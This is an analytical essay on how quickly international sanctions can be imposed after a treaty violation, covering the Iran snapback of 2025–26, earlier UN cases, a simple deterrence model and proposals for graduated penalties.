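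An official's report can bring back sanctions without a vote. In November 1995, as part of the peace settlement for Bosnia, Resolution 1022 suspended the sanctions on Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The High Representative, a diplomat who oversaw the civilian side of the settlement, and the commander of the international force could each report a serious breach by Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serbs. The sanctions would then return on the fifth day after the Council received the report unless the Council decided otherwise, so Russia could not have vetoed their return. But such a rule relies on one official to act, and he may hesitate to endanger a peace he is supposed to protect. Neither official used the power before the Council lifted the sanctions for good in October 1996.

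A national law can impose sanctions without a vote by an international council. Since 1994, US law has required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any state without recognised nuclear status that explodes a nuclear device. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. The law deterred neither India nor Pakistan, which carried out its own tests at the end of the month. In July Congress exempted credit for farm exports, because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan.

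The World Trade Organization's dispute rules resemble the Iran mechanism, since in both cases disagreement lets the penalty go ahead. A WTO ruling stands unless all members reject it, and the same rule applied when the winner of a trade dispute asked for permission to retaliate. But a neutral panel had to judge a WTO complaint first, which often took more than a year, while one government's complaint was enough under the Iran deal.

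### Haiti, 1993

The Haitian army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991. On 16 June 1993 the Security Council adopted Resolution 841, which banned sales of oil and arms to Haiti and froze the military government's foreign assets. The sanctions began on 23 June. Ten days later the army's commander, General Raoul Cédras, signed an agreement to let Aristide return by 30 October. On 27 August, after Haiti's parliament had approved Aristide's choice of prime minister, the Council suspended the sanctions in Resolution 861 but said it was ready to end the suspension immediately if the parties did not carry out the agreement.

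On 11 October an armed crowd at the harbour of Port-au-Prince stopped an American ship from landing soldiers for a UN training mission. Two days later the Council adopted Resolution 873, under which the sanctions would return at the end of 18 October unless the UN Secretary-General reported that Haiti's rulers were fully carrying out the agreement. He made no such report, and the embargo came back a week after the harbour incident and 52 days after its suspension.

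Resolution 861 had only warned that the Council might vote to restore sanctions. Resolution 873 was more automatic because sanctions would return on a set date unless an official certified that Haiti was complying. But the Council could act quickly mainly because no permanent member wanted to protect the Haitian army. Haiti is therefore good evidence that reusing old sanctions saves time, but we can learn little from it about how such a rule works when a great power objects.

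The restored embargo did not bring Aristide back. Cédras stayed in power for almost another year and agreed to leave only in September 1994, when American troops were about to invade. Suspending the sanctions before Aristide's return may have been a mistake, since it gave Haiti's importers seven weeks to refill their fuel tanks.

### How the Iran mechanism worked

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. For example, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the UN sanctions but allowed any participant in the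 deal to bring them back.

The procedure had two stages, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). A participant that accused Iran of "significant non-performance" first took its complaint to the Joint Commission, a body of all the participants, which had 15 days to settle it. If the commission failed, the foreign ministers had another 15 days, during which a three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion. The commission then had five days to consider that opinion. This stage took up to 35 days unless the participants agreed by consensus to extend either 15-day period, so Iran could not prolong it alone.

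If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council. Unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions returned. Any member of the Council could submit a draft, and if none did so within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.

Under that draft, the Council voted on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than whether to impose them, so a veto brought the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reportedly helped devise this arrangement.

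In the earlier example of a fifteen-member council, all five permanent members supported a measure only about 17 percent of the time. If the measure would continue sanctions relief, sanctions return in about 83 percent of cases, even though most members usually want the relief to continue. The rule is also risky for an innocent state, because a single permanent member can both make the complaint and veto the relief.

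The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two to three months in late 2013. The deal also set a deadline for access to suspected undeclared sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what access was necessary. The decision needed the votes of five of the commission's eight members, so China, Russia and Iran together could not block it. Iran then had three days to comply. The following table adds up the longest times, without extensions.

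| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a suspected site | 24 | 24 |
| Joint Commission | 15 | 39 |
| Foreign ministers, with the advisory board working in parallel | 15 | 54 |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 59 |
| Security Council | 30 | 89 |

If inspectors asked for access on the day Iran began racing to build a bomb, the sanctions would return with about nine months of the year left. If they learned of the breach at a declared site and needed no special access, the procedure would take 65 days and leave about ten months. Either would be much faster than the four years that passed before the first UN sanctions on Iran. Nine months might still be too short for economic pressure to work, as it was in 2012–13, but it would give governments time to negotiate or add other measures.

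The mechanism had three other limits. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed lawfully under the deal. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The right to trigger the mechanism would expire on 18 October 2025.

### Six years of breaches

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore all American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium by about 1 percent, and then that it had exceeded the limit on enrichment. In January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges.

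Britain, France and Germany (the E3) started the dispute procedure that month but later suspended it. They still hoped to save the deal, and the mechanism could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, however small the breach. That would probably have ended what remained of the deal. The mechanism could also be used only once.

In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231. A UN ban on arms sales to and from Iran was due to expire in two months, and the Security Council had just refused to extend it. On 20 August the United States notified the Council of Iran's breaches. It argued that it was still a participant in the nuclear deal, even though it had left, because the resolution listed it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and its president declined to act on the notification. In September the United States declared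 the sanctions restored, but the UN Secretary-General took no steps to apply them and almost no other government recognised them. President Joe Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The United States read Resolution 2231 to mean that the sanctions had returned automatically, because the Council had adopted no resolution to stop them. Other governments held that the countdown to their return had never started. The resolution provided no court to settle the dispute, so the outcome depended on which reading governments accepted.

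In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usually considered weapons-grade. Indirect talks between Washington and Tehran failed in 2022. By July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated that Iran needed only one or two weeks to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, less than the 30-day wait alone before sanctions could return. The negotiators had planned for Iran to need a year, and the mechanism could have restored sanctions well within that time, but the other participants let the breaches accumulate until it was too short.

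The Europeans had understandable reasons to wait. In 2019 the breaches were small and reversible, and Iran presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. Iran had also threatened to leave the NPT if sanctions returned, and leaving would have ended its duty to accept inspections. At each point, the next breach looked less harmful than the collapse of the deal. A rule that brought back a limited sanction after each breach might have been easier to use.

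### The summer of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks interrupted enrichment before anyone triggered the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, wrote that Iran no longer appeared to be enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants, but that it still had the capacity and materials to resume.

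The strikes also left the inspectors unable to account for Iran's most dangerous material, the 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that it held before the attack. According to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025), Iran had probably moved this stock to storage at Isfahan too deep underground for American bombs to destroy.

The E3 warned that they would trigger the mechanism by the end of August unless Iran returned to serious negotiations. They had to consider both the expiry date in October and, as Security Council Report notes, Russia's turn as president of the Security Council that month. A Russian president could not lawfully have stopped the sanctions from returning by withholding the draft, because the sanctions would return if no resolution passed. But the Council's president had refused to act on the American notification in 2020, and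 a second refusal would have made the legal position less clear. The deadlines probably influenced the date more than any particular breach did.

The E3 also offered to extend the mechanism for a limited time if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but a meeting in Geneva on 25 August ended without agreement. On 28 August the E3 notified the Council. They put Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at more than 8,400 kilograms, over forty times the limit.

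South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, introduced the required draft on the 8th. The next day Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on an arrangement to resume inspections. The timing suggests that the deadline put some pressure on Iran, but the arrangement set no dates for access to the bombed sites, and the Europeans considered it insufficient.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so no veto was needed to defeat it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the South Korean representative said his country abstained to encourage further diplomacy. A week later, Russia and China put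 forward a draft to extend the deal by six months, until 18 April 2026. The United Nations recorded that every member voted the same way as before, and the draft failed.

The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the start of 28 September. It was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so some UN documents give that date. The sanctions included bans on uranium enrichment and missile-technology transfers, an arms embargo and asset freezes. On 29 September the European Union also brought back the measures it had suspended. This took one day, compared with almost four months in 2007, because the EU had kept the old texts in reserve.

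The decision came 30 days after the notification, but almost six years and three months after the first breach in July 2019. The delay from the first breach was nearly two years longer than the Council had needed to impose sanctions by ordinary votes after the 2002 disclosure.

The economic effect is harder to judge. The United States had restored its own sanctions seven years earlier, so much of the possible damage to Iran's economy had already happened. The UN sanctions had never banned purchases of Iranian oil, so China could keep buying it without breaking them. Their return may have discouraged some banks and shipping companies that had been willing to ignore American pressure.

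Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said it would not leave the NPT, despite earlier threats to do so. At the time, according to Davenport, the IAEA had access only to Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran, neither of which Israel or the United States had bombed. Iran had already shut inspectors out of the other sites after the strikes, and the snapback may have ended a chance for them to return. Losing access makes the next violation harder to detect, and governments should weigh that risk before they trigger such a mechanism.

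### Whether the trigger was valid

Iran had rejected the E3's right to use the mechanism even before they tried to. In a letter to the Council on 20 July 2025, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi argued that the three countries had lost their status as participants by violating their own commitments, so any attempt to trigger it would be "null and void". He accused them of failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left the deal and of keeping some national sanctions in place. Russia made a similar argument and added that the E3 had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which in its view had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance.

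Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance and notify the Council. France later told the Council that the procedure fully complied with paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, according to a United Nations transcript.

The wording of the deal and the resolution favours the E3. Neither text says that a participant loses its right to complain by breaking a commitment. If they did, an accused state could disable the mechanism by making a counter-accusation. The E3 had also never left the deal, unlike the United States, which had left before it tried to use the mechanism in 2020. The E3 said then that a country outside the deal could not use it.

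Russia's point about the dispute procedure is stronger. Under the deal, a notification should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure, and the E3 had suspended the procedure they started in 2020. The E3 could answer that five years of talks were enough, and that the resolution does not require states to complete the procedure first. The resolution could have prevented this argument by specifying what happens when a complaint is suspended.

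Russia and China also argued that, because the notification was invalid, Resolution 2231 had expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and that the Council's authority to consider Iran's nuclear programme under that agenda item had ended with it. The E3 and most other members held that only the provisions suspending the sanctions had ended. The Council could have settled the dispute with a new resolution, but each side could veto the other's text.

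Other governments responded more favourably to the E3's trigger than to the American one in 2020. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The UN Secretariat, which had done nothing after the American notification, later proposed experts to monitor the restored sanctions. The E3's action therefore had more practical effect than the American one, although Russia and China rejected both.

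### The sanctions committee in 2026

The mechanism removed the veto over the return of sanctions, but it could not make governments comply with them. UN sanctions also rely on a panel of experts and on a committee of all Council members, which keeps the list of targets and answers questions about exemptions. Resolution 1737 created the committee for Iran in 2006. The committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block its work by objecting.

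Russia and China first refused to agree on a chair for the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee. The Council allocates all its committee chairs together, so the other committees, including the one on North Korea, were left without permanent chairs too. In March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency, took on the functions of the Iran committee's chair, and drafted the report the committee is supposed to make every 90 days. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China objected to the report and blocked the Council's programme of work for the month because it included a briefing on the committee.

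The United States called the meeting anyway, on 12 March. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda, which no permanent member can veto, and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the American representative told the meeting that all UN members should be applying the arms embargo, the ban on missile technology and the asset freezes. The majority could discuss the committee but could not make it function. In April Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. They also rejected all eight experts the Secretariat had proposed for the panel.

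By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, having begun joint air strikes in February. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting, and in June the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding, but renewed clashes soon undermined it. Because of the war, it is almost impossible to tell how much the restored sanctions affected Iran's conduct and how much military force did.

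On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such referral in twenty years, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The referral came almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, compared with about four months in 2005–06. The sanctions committee, which would ordinarily have monitored compliance with the Council's measures, had not met in the year since its return.

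Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it. Russia argued that the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme in October 2025, so the meeting itself had no legal basis, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain answered that the sanctions still bound every UN member, with or without a panel. The British ambassador also accused Russia of helping Iran to evade sanctions and of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

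The snapback restored the sanctions with no end date, so Russia and China would have needed a new resolution to lift them. But the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it, which gave Russia and China a veto over monitoring. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, but it cannot do much without a chair or consensus. A future treaty could avoid part of this problem by keeping its monitors in place until the council votes to remove them, and by letting an official appoint them. It would still have to rely on governments to stop the banned trade.

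The United States soon looked for a way to bypass the Council. On 1 October it was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team for North Korea is a precedent.

When the Council discussed Iran again on 27 October 2026, it first had to vote on whether the subject belonged on its agenda. The result was once more 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the agency's inspectors were working only at Bushehr. Thirteen months after the sanctions returned, they still could not verify the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The French ambassador had told the Council in September that this was enough for about ten nuclear devices.

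## What makes a threat of rapid sanctions credible

The snapback spared Britain, France and Germany a vote in the Security Council, but they still had to decide to use it, and they waited more than six years after Iran's first breach. A government thinking of cheating has to guess such decisions in advance, including how much it can gain before sanctions take effect, how likely they are to come, and how long other states will keep them up.

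### The longest delay that still deters

Suppose a government gains *b* a month for as long as it violates a treaty. Other states catch and punish it with probability *p*. If they do, their sanctions take effect *L* months after the violation began, and from then on the government loses *c* a month instead of gaining *b*. It discounts the future at a rate of *r* a month.

If nobody responded, the violation would be worth *b*/*r* today. Sanctions make the violator worse off by *b* + *c* a month from month *L* onward, which has a present value of (*b* + *c*)e^(−*rL*)/*r*. Since they come only with probability *p*, compliance pays if

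*b*/*r* ≤ *p*(*b* + *c*)e^(−*rL*)/*r*.

Multiplying by *r*, dividing by *b* and taking logarithms gives the longest delay that still deters:

*L* ≤ (1/*r*) ln[*p*(1 + *c*/*b*)].

With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.05, sanctions can arrive about 22 months after a violation starts and still deter a government that is certain to face them. If the chance of sanctions is one half, they have to arrive within 8 months. If it is one third, even instant sanctions would only just cancel the gain from the violation.

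A discount rate of 5 percent a month is high, since a gain a year from now counts for only 55 percent of the same gain today. That rate might suit a leader who fears losing office. At 1 percent a month, the limit rises to 110 months if sanctions are certain and 41 months if the chance is even. It stays at zero if the chance is one third, because the expected penalty is then too small to deter even a patient government facing immediate sanctions. Doubling the penalty, *c*, to 4 raises that limit to about 10 months at the 5 percent rate, although the sanctions that hurt most have often taken the longest to agree.

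The probability *p* depends on whether other governments will respond to a violation as well as on whether they will detect it. If a government is sure that others will notice its violation but sees only an even chance that they will act, its limit is 8 months, the same as if detection had an even chance and punishment were certain to follow. Better satellites would do little to deter such a government.

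Sanctions must start much sooner if the violator also reaches a result that nobody can undo. Suppose it reaches that result after 12 months, and the result is worth 50 months of the ordinary gain. Discounted to the start, the result is worth about 27 and the ordinary gain 20, so the violation is worth 47 in all. Certain and permanent sanctions from the first day would impose a loss of 60, which is enough to deter the violator. Each month of delay reduces that loss, and after less than five months it no longer outweighs the gain. Without the irreversible result, the limit for the same sanctions was 22 months. If the result is worth more than about 73 months of ordinary gain, even immediate sanctions are not enough to deter the violation.

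These figures assume sanctions that cost the violator money without interrupting its work. If a denial measure stops the work before month 12, the violator doesn't get the prize, and the ordinary penalty is again large enough to deter it. Interruption therefore also helps deterrence, because a government that expects others to stop it in time has less to gain by trying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a related comparison for a pause in AI development.

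The formula assumes sanctions are certain once other states have caught the violator. In practice, for the threat to be credible, the violator has to believe that the states threatening it will bear the cost of sanctions, stay in the coalition, keep the sanctions on for long enough, and lift them when it complies again.

### Paying for sanctions and holding a coalition together

Sanctions are costly to the states that impose them, so each would rather let others do it. According to Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, one state usually takes the lead and tries to bring in the rest by linking sanctions to something else they care about. It may threaten to punish states that stay out or offer payments to those that join. The leader must then convince these states that it will follow through, which is a separate problem from convincing the violator. During the 1982 dispute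 over the Soviet gas pipeline, for example, members of Congress introduced bills to end the American sanctions. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war with the European allies.

Martin (1992) argues in *Coercive cooperation* that the state leading a sanctions effort is more believable when backing down would embarrass it. Political scientists call the price of backing down an audience cost. The leading state can raise this cost by adopting sanctions that are expensive for itself and by working through an international institution. Martin tests the argument on 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and four detailed histories, including the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline and Britain's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. In the 99 cases, costly sanctions went together with high levels of cooperation. She concludes that institutions and the leading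 state's willingness to bear heavy costs matter most for credibility.

Martin's finding is compatible with the record of the Security Council, which took longest over the most expensive sanctions. She measures the cost to the leader, whereas the Council's delays came from the cost to states whose votes the leader needed. A leader that makes sacrifices itself may persuade others to follow, while one that mainly asks China to give up Chinese trade should expect a long negotiation. The correlation could also arise because governments are readier to choose expensive sanctions when they already expect others to join. Martin notes that a collection of actual sanctions omits disputes in which every state waited for another to lead and nobody did.

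Getting states to join sanctions is not enough, because they can later leave. Statistical studies had found that sanctions with more international cooperation did no better, and sometimes worse, than sanctions with less. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) tested three explanations for this on cases that Hufbauer and colleagues had collected. Broad coalitions might form mainly over disputes in which neither side will give way, they might commit themselves to demands too rigid to allow a compromise with the target, or they might fall apart after the sanctions begin.

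The evidence supported only the last explanation. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, and sanctions justified by the principle of sovereignty did not last longer. But across 110 cases, more cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions when no international organisation backed the sanctions, and with larger concessions when one did.

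Smuggling does not seem to explain the difference between coalitions with and without an institution. If private traders had been undermining the coalitions that lacked one, broader cooperation should not have increased the target's economic losses, but it did. Drezner therefore blames governments that join the sanctions and later change their policy.

His main example is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it in January 1980, Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and Canada later increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo three months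 after taking office.

According to Drezner, an institution can prevent such a collapse in several ways. It can channel payments to wavering members, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others are holding firm. A mandate also helps leaders resist exporters at home. In 1993–94 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents. Threatening to punish states that leave is less useful, because the remaining members usually have little reason to carry out the threat.

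Added together, Drezner's estimates put a broad coalition with institutional backing only somewhat ahead of a state acting alone, and a broad coalition without it far behind both. The estimates are uncertain, because an organisation backed the sanctions in only 24 cases and may have done so when its members already agreed. The West African sanctions on Niger had institutional backing but lasted less than seven months. Still, the estimates suggest that acting fast without an institution is risky, because governments can assemble an ad hoc coalition in days, but a violator that expects it to collapse has good reason to wait.

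### Keeping sanctions on and taking them off

A coalition that stays together may still forgive too soon. Suppose sanctions last only *D* months, after which the violator, which has never given in, gains *b* a month again. The longest delay that deters becomes

*L* ≤ (1/*r*) ln[*p*(1 + *c*/*b*)(1 − e^(−*rD*))].

The table uses the same values as before.

| Chance of sanctions | Longest delay if they are permanent | Longest delay if they last two years |
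|---|---|---|
| Certain | 22 months | 15 months |
| One half | 8 months | 1 month |
| One third | None | None |

Patience now makes a violator harder to deter. At a discount rate of 1 percent a month, two years of sanctions deter nobody, even if they are certain and immediate, because the gains that follow outweigh them. A government that plans decades ahead will worry more about how long sanctions last than about how soon they start.

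Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found a similar relationship in a model of a trade treaty. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by withdrawing from the agreement for a time. At an interest rate of 5 percent a period, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than the benefit of cooperating, so they need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

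Under their rule, a penalty must be large enough that the violator loses at least as much as it could gain from the violation. A penalty equal to the harm done to other states may be fairer, but it deters only if that harm is at least as large as the violator's gain.

The fourth expectation is that sanctions will end after the violator stops, since otherwise it has no reason to stop. But if they end the moment it stops, it can cheat until they arrive, return to compliance and keep what it has gained. Suppose sanctions arrive after six months and the violator stops at once. With *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.05, they would have to continue for almost four more months to cancel its profit, and longer if it had a chance of escaping detection. Fixing this extra period beforehand would let the violator know that it will lose its past gains and when the sanctions will end.

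Coalitions often find it hard to make such an offer. A demand based on a principle leaves little room for partial concessions. In late 1990, for example, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two islands, but accepting would have meant giving up the principle that held the coalition together. Most of the states that sanctioned South Africa kept their sanctions until it had dismantled every part of apartheid, although the government began making concessions in 1989. Drezner found no general tendency for such demands to prolong sanctions, so they need not cause a deadlock. But the violator has to know in advance what counts as compliance.

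### Whether violators need punishing or helping

All these calculations assume a government that weighs gains against penalties and decides to cheat. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Chayes, a former senior Air Force official, argue that this is unusual and that most apparent violations have other causes. Treaty language may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or expertise to carry out its promises, or the required changes may take time. The Chayeses regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would rather clarify the rules, settle disputes and help states comply, an approach known as the managerial school.

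Chayes and Chayes's examples from the Cold War support part of this. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them, although the first strategic arms agreement forbade deliberate concealment from satellites. The two sides settled the matter in the next treaty by banning shelters that obstructed verification. Chayes and Chayes also think nearly all the arms-control violations Washington alleged against Moscow were contestable, with the Krasnoyarsk radar as the exception.

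The history of that exception may weaken their argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It had earlier placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably too far, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this lack of reaction had contributed to the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk. If so, a prompt response to the earlier radars might have prevented a clear violation later.

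Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that formal punishment is rare, but they deny that this makes punishment unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign. Governments that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may instead agree to one that requires little more than they had already planned, and comply with it without the threat of punishment. For example, the first strategic arms agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

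Downs and colleagues give the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, as an example of an ambitious treaty. It allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to displace up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones displaced closer to 36,000. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent heavier than announced. A lack of money or skill doesn't explain why a navy would build a ship larger than allowed. They add that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

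The end of the Cold War complicates the case made by Downs and colleagues. The INF Treaty eliminated classes of missiles, and the START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, yet neither provided for sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made some of these cuts anyway. That may be right, but nobody can observe what Moscow would have done without the treaties. Punishment can also work without a formal clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that fear of retaliation for a dramatic breach helped to sustain some US–Soviet agreements.

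The case for penalties is stronger when a treaty asks a state to give up something it badly wants. The managerial school is more persuasive about the first few weeks after an apparent violation, when other governments do not yet know whether it was cheating or a misunderstanding. Domestic regulators face the same uncertainty with firms. According to *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, regulators and firms can cooperate if the regulator is willing to forgive, the firms care about future encounters, and suitable sanctions are available. A treaty council could likewise begin with questions and assistance, as long as everyone knows what penalties will follow if those fail.

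### How speed multiplies mistakes

A council that acts on the first alarm will often sanction an innocent state. Suppose 2 percent of the parties to a treaty are cheating, and an alarm catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the innocent parties. Five percent is the highest false-alarm rate that the IAEA usually allows in each of its statistical tests. The table shows the results for 1,000 parties, or for 1,000 separate checks on fewer parties.

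| Stage | Cheating | Innocent | Chance that a flagged party is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one alarm | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent alarm | About 16 | About 2.5 | 87% |

Almost three quarters of those accused after a single alarm are innocent, even though the test looks accurate. The innocent far outnumber the cheats, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Requiring a second alarm to confirm the first removes most of these mistakes.

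The second test also lowers the chance of catching a violator from 90 to 81 percent. With the earlier values, this reduces the longest delay in sanctions that still deters violations from about 20 months to 18. That loss is small if the test takes a few weeks, but a violator that needs only two weeks would finish before the test was complete.

A second test improves accuracy this much only if it is independent of the first. Six American agencies could examine the same Soviet explosions in 1987 and still share a mistaken assumption about the geology. If half of the innocent parties flagged once are flagged again for the same reason, only 40 percent of the parties flagged twice would be cheating. A visit by inspectors is therefore a much better second test than another reading of the same satellite image.

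In this example, mistaken sanctions weaken deterrence only slightly. A state that risks punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply, but an error rate of 5 percent shortens the tolerable delay by only about a month. Mistakes probably do more damage to the coalition, because governments that have paid for sanctions on an innocent state will be slower to join the next time, and a real violator will cite the mistake in its defense.

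### Rules that follow, and the case against each

Penalties agreed beforehand, such as the snapback, reduce the doubt about whether other states will act. But negotiators have to set the penalty before they know what the violation will be. If it is too small, a rich state can accept it and keep violating the treaty. If it is too large for the breaches that occur, other governments will hesitate to use it, as the Europeans did with Iran. A scale of penalties reduces this problem, although the parties will then argue about which penalty a breach warrants.

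Reversible first steps make sense because the first alarm is often wrong. A council might suspend export licences for 30 days, or hold a shipment in port, while inspectors investigate. After one alarm there are 18 guilty parties for every 49 innocent ones, so a measure is worthwhile only if the harm it does to an innocent party is less than about 37 percent of the good it does against a guilty one. Few severe sanctions would meet that standard. The main difficulty, suggested by Martin's work, is that cheap measures show little resolve, so a violator may conclude that the coalition will never go further. The first step would be more convincing if a costlier one were set to follow on a fixed date unless the suspect let inspectors in.

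The same calculation supports requiring stronger evidence for harsher penalties. After two independent alarms, a measure can be worthwhile on balance even if the harm it would do to an innocent party is up to six or seven times the good it would do against a guilty one. One alarm could therefore lead to an inspection, a second to a ban on sensitive goods, and a formal finding to broad economic sanctions. However, a clever violator will exploit these steps by staying just below each threshold, as the Soviet Union may have done with its radars, or by contesting every step to gain time. Each step therefore needs a deadline, and a refusal to admit inspectors has to count as evidence in itself. If breakout takes only weeks, there may be time for only one step.

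Compensating states that impose sanctions would reduce the temptation that broke the grain embargo. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state with special economic problems caused by sanctions consult the Security Council, but it provides no money. A fund the parties had already paid into would be more believable than a promise made during a crisis. But it could become very expensive, because the violator can offer suppliers more, as the Soviet Union did with its 25 percent premium, and states will be tempted to exaggerate their losses. A fund could perhaps protect a few vulnerable neighbours or essential suppliers, but hardly every exporter in a large coalition.

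Each party could place money or securities in escrow with a neutral custodian and forfeit part of them after a finding that it had violated the agreement. Other states would not have to give up any trade, and customs officers and banks would not have to implement anything. The 2013 interim agreement with Iran used a related idea when it released frozen oil money in instalments as Iran kept its promises. But a deposit has to be as large as what the violator stands to gain. In the example with the irreversible prize, it would have to equal at least 47 months of the ordinary gain, even if forfeiture were immediate and certain. Russia had large central bank reserves within the coalition's reach in 2022 and invaded Ukraine anyway. Great powers saw those reserves frozen and are unlikely to volunteer a deposit of that size.

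Reviewing sanctions after they are imposed lets a council act quickly and correct mistakes later. An independent panel could examine the evidence within, say, 60 days, end unjustified sanctions and award damages to the state they had harmed. It would also confirm when a real violator had done enough to have sanctions lifted. But a review date gives the violator a reason to hold out and wavering members a chance to leave. The European Community banned imports from Argentina within two weeks of the invasion of the Falklands in 1982, but only for a month at first, and Ireland and Italy dropped out when the ban came up for renewal. Letting the panel decide whether the evidence holds would avoid another vote that a single member might block, provided that governments accept the panel's judgement when it goes against them.

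## How much time a violation of an AI agreement would leave

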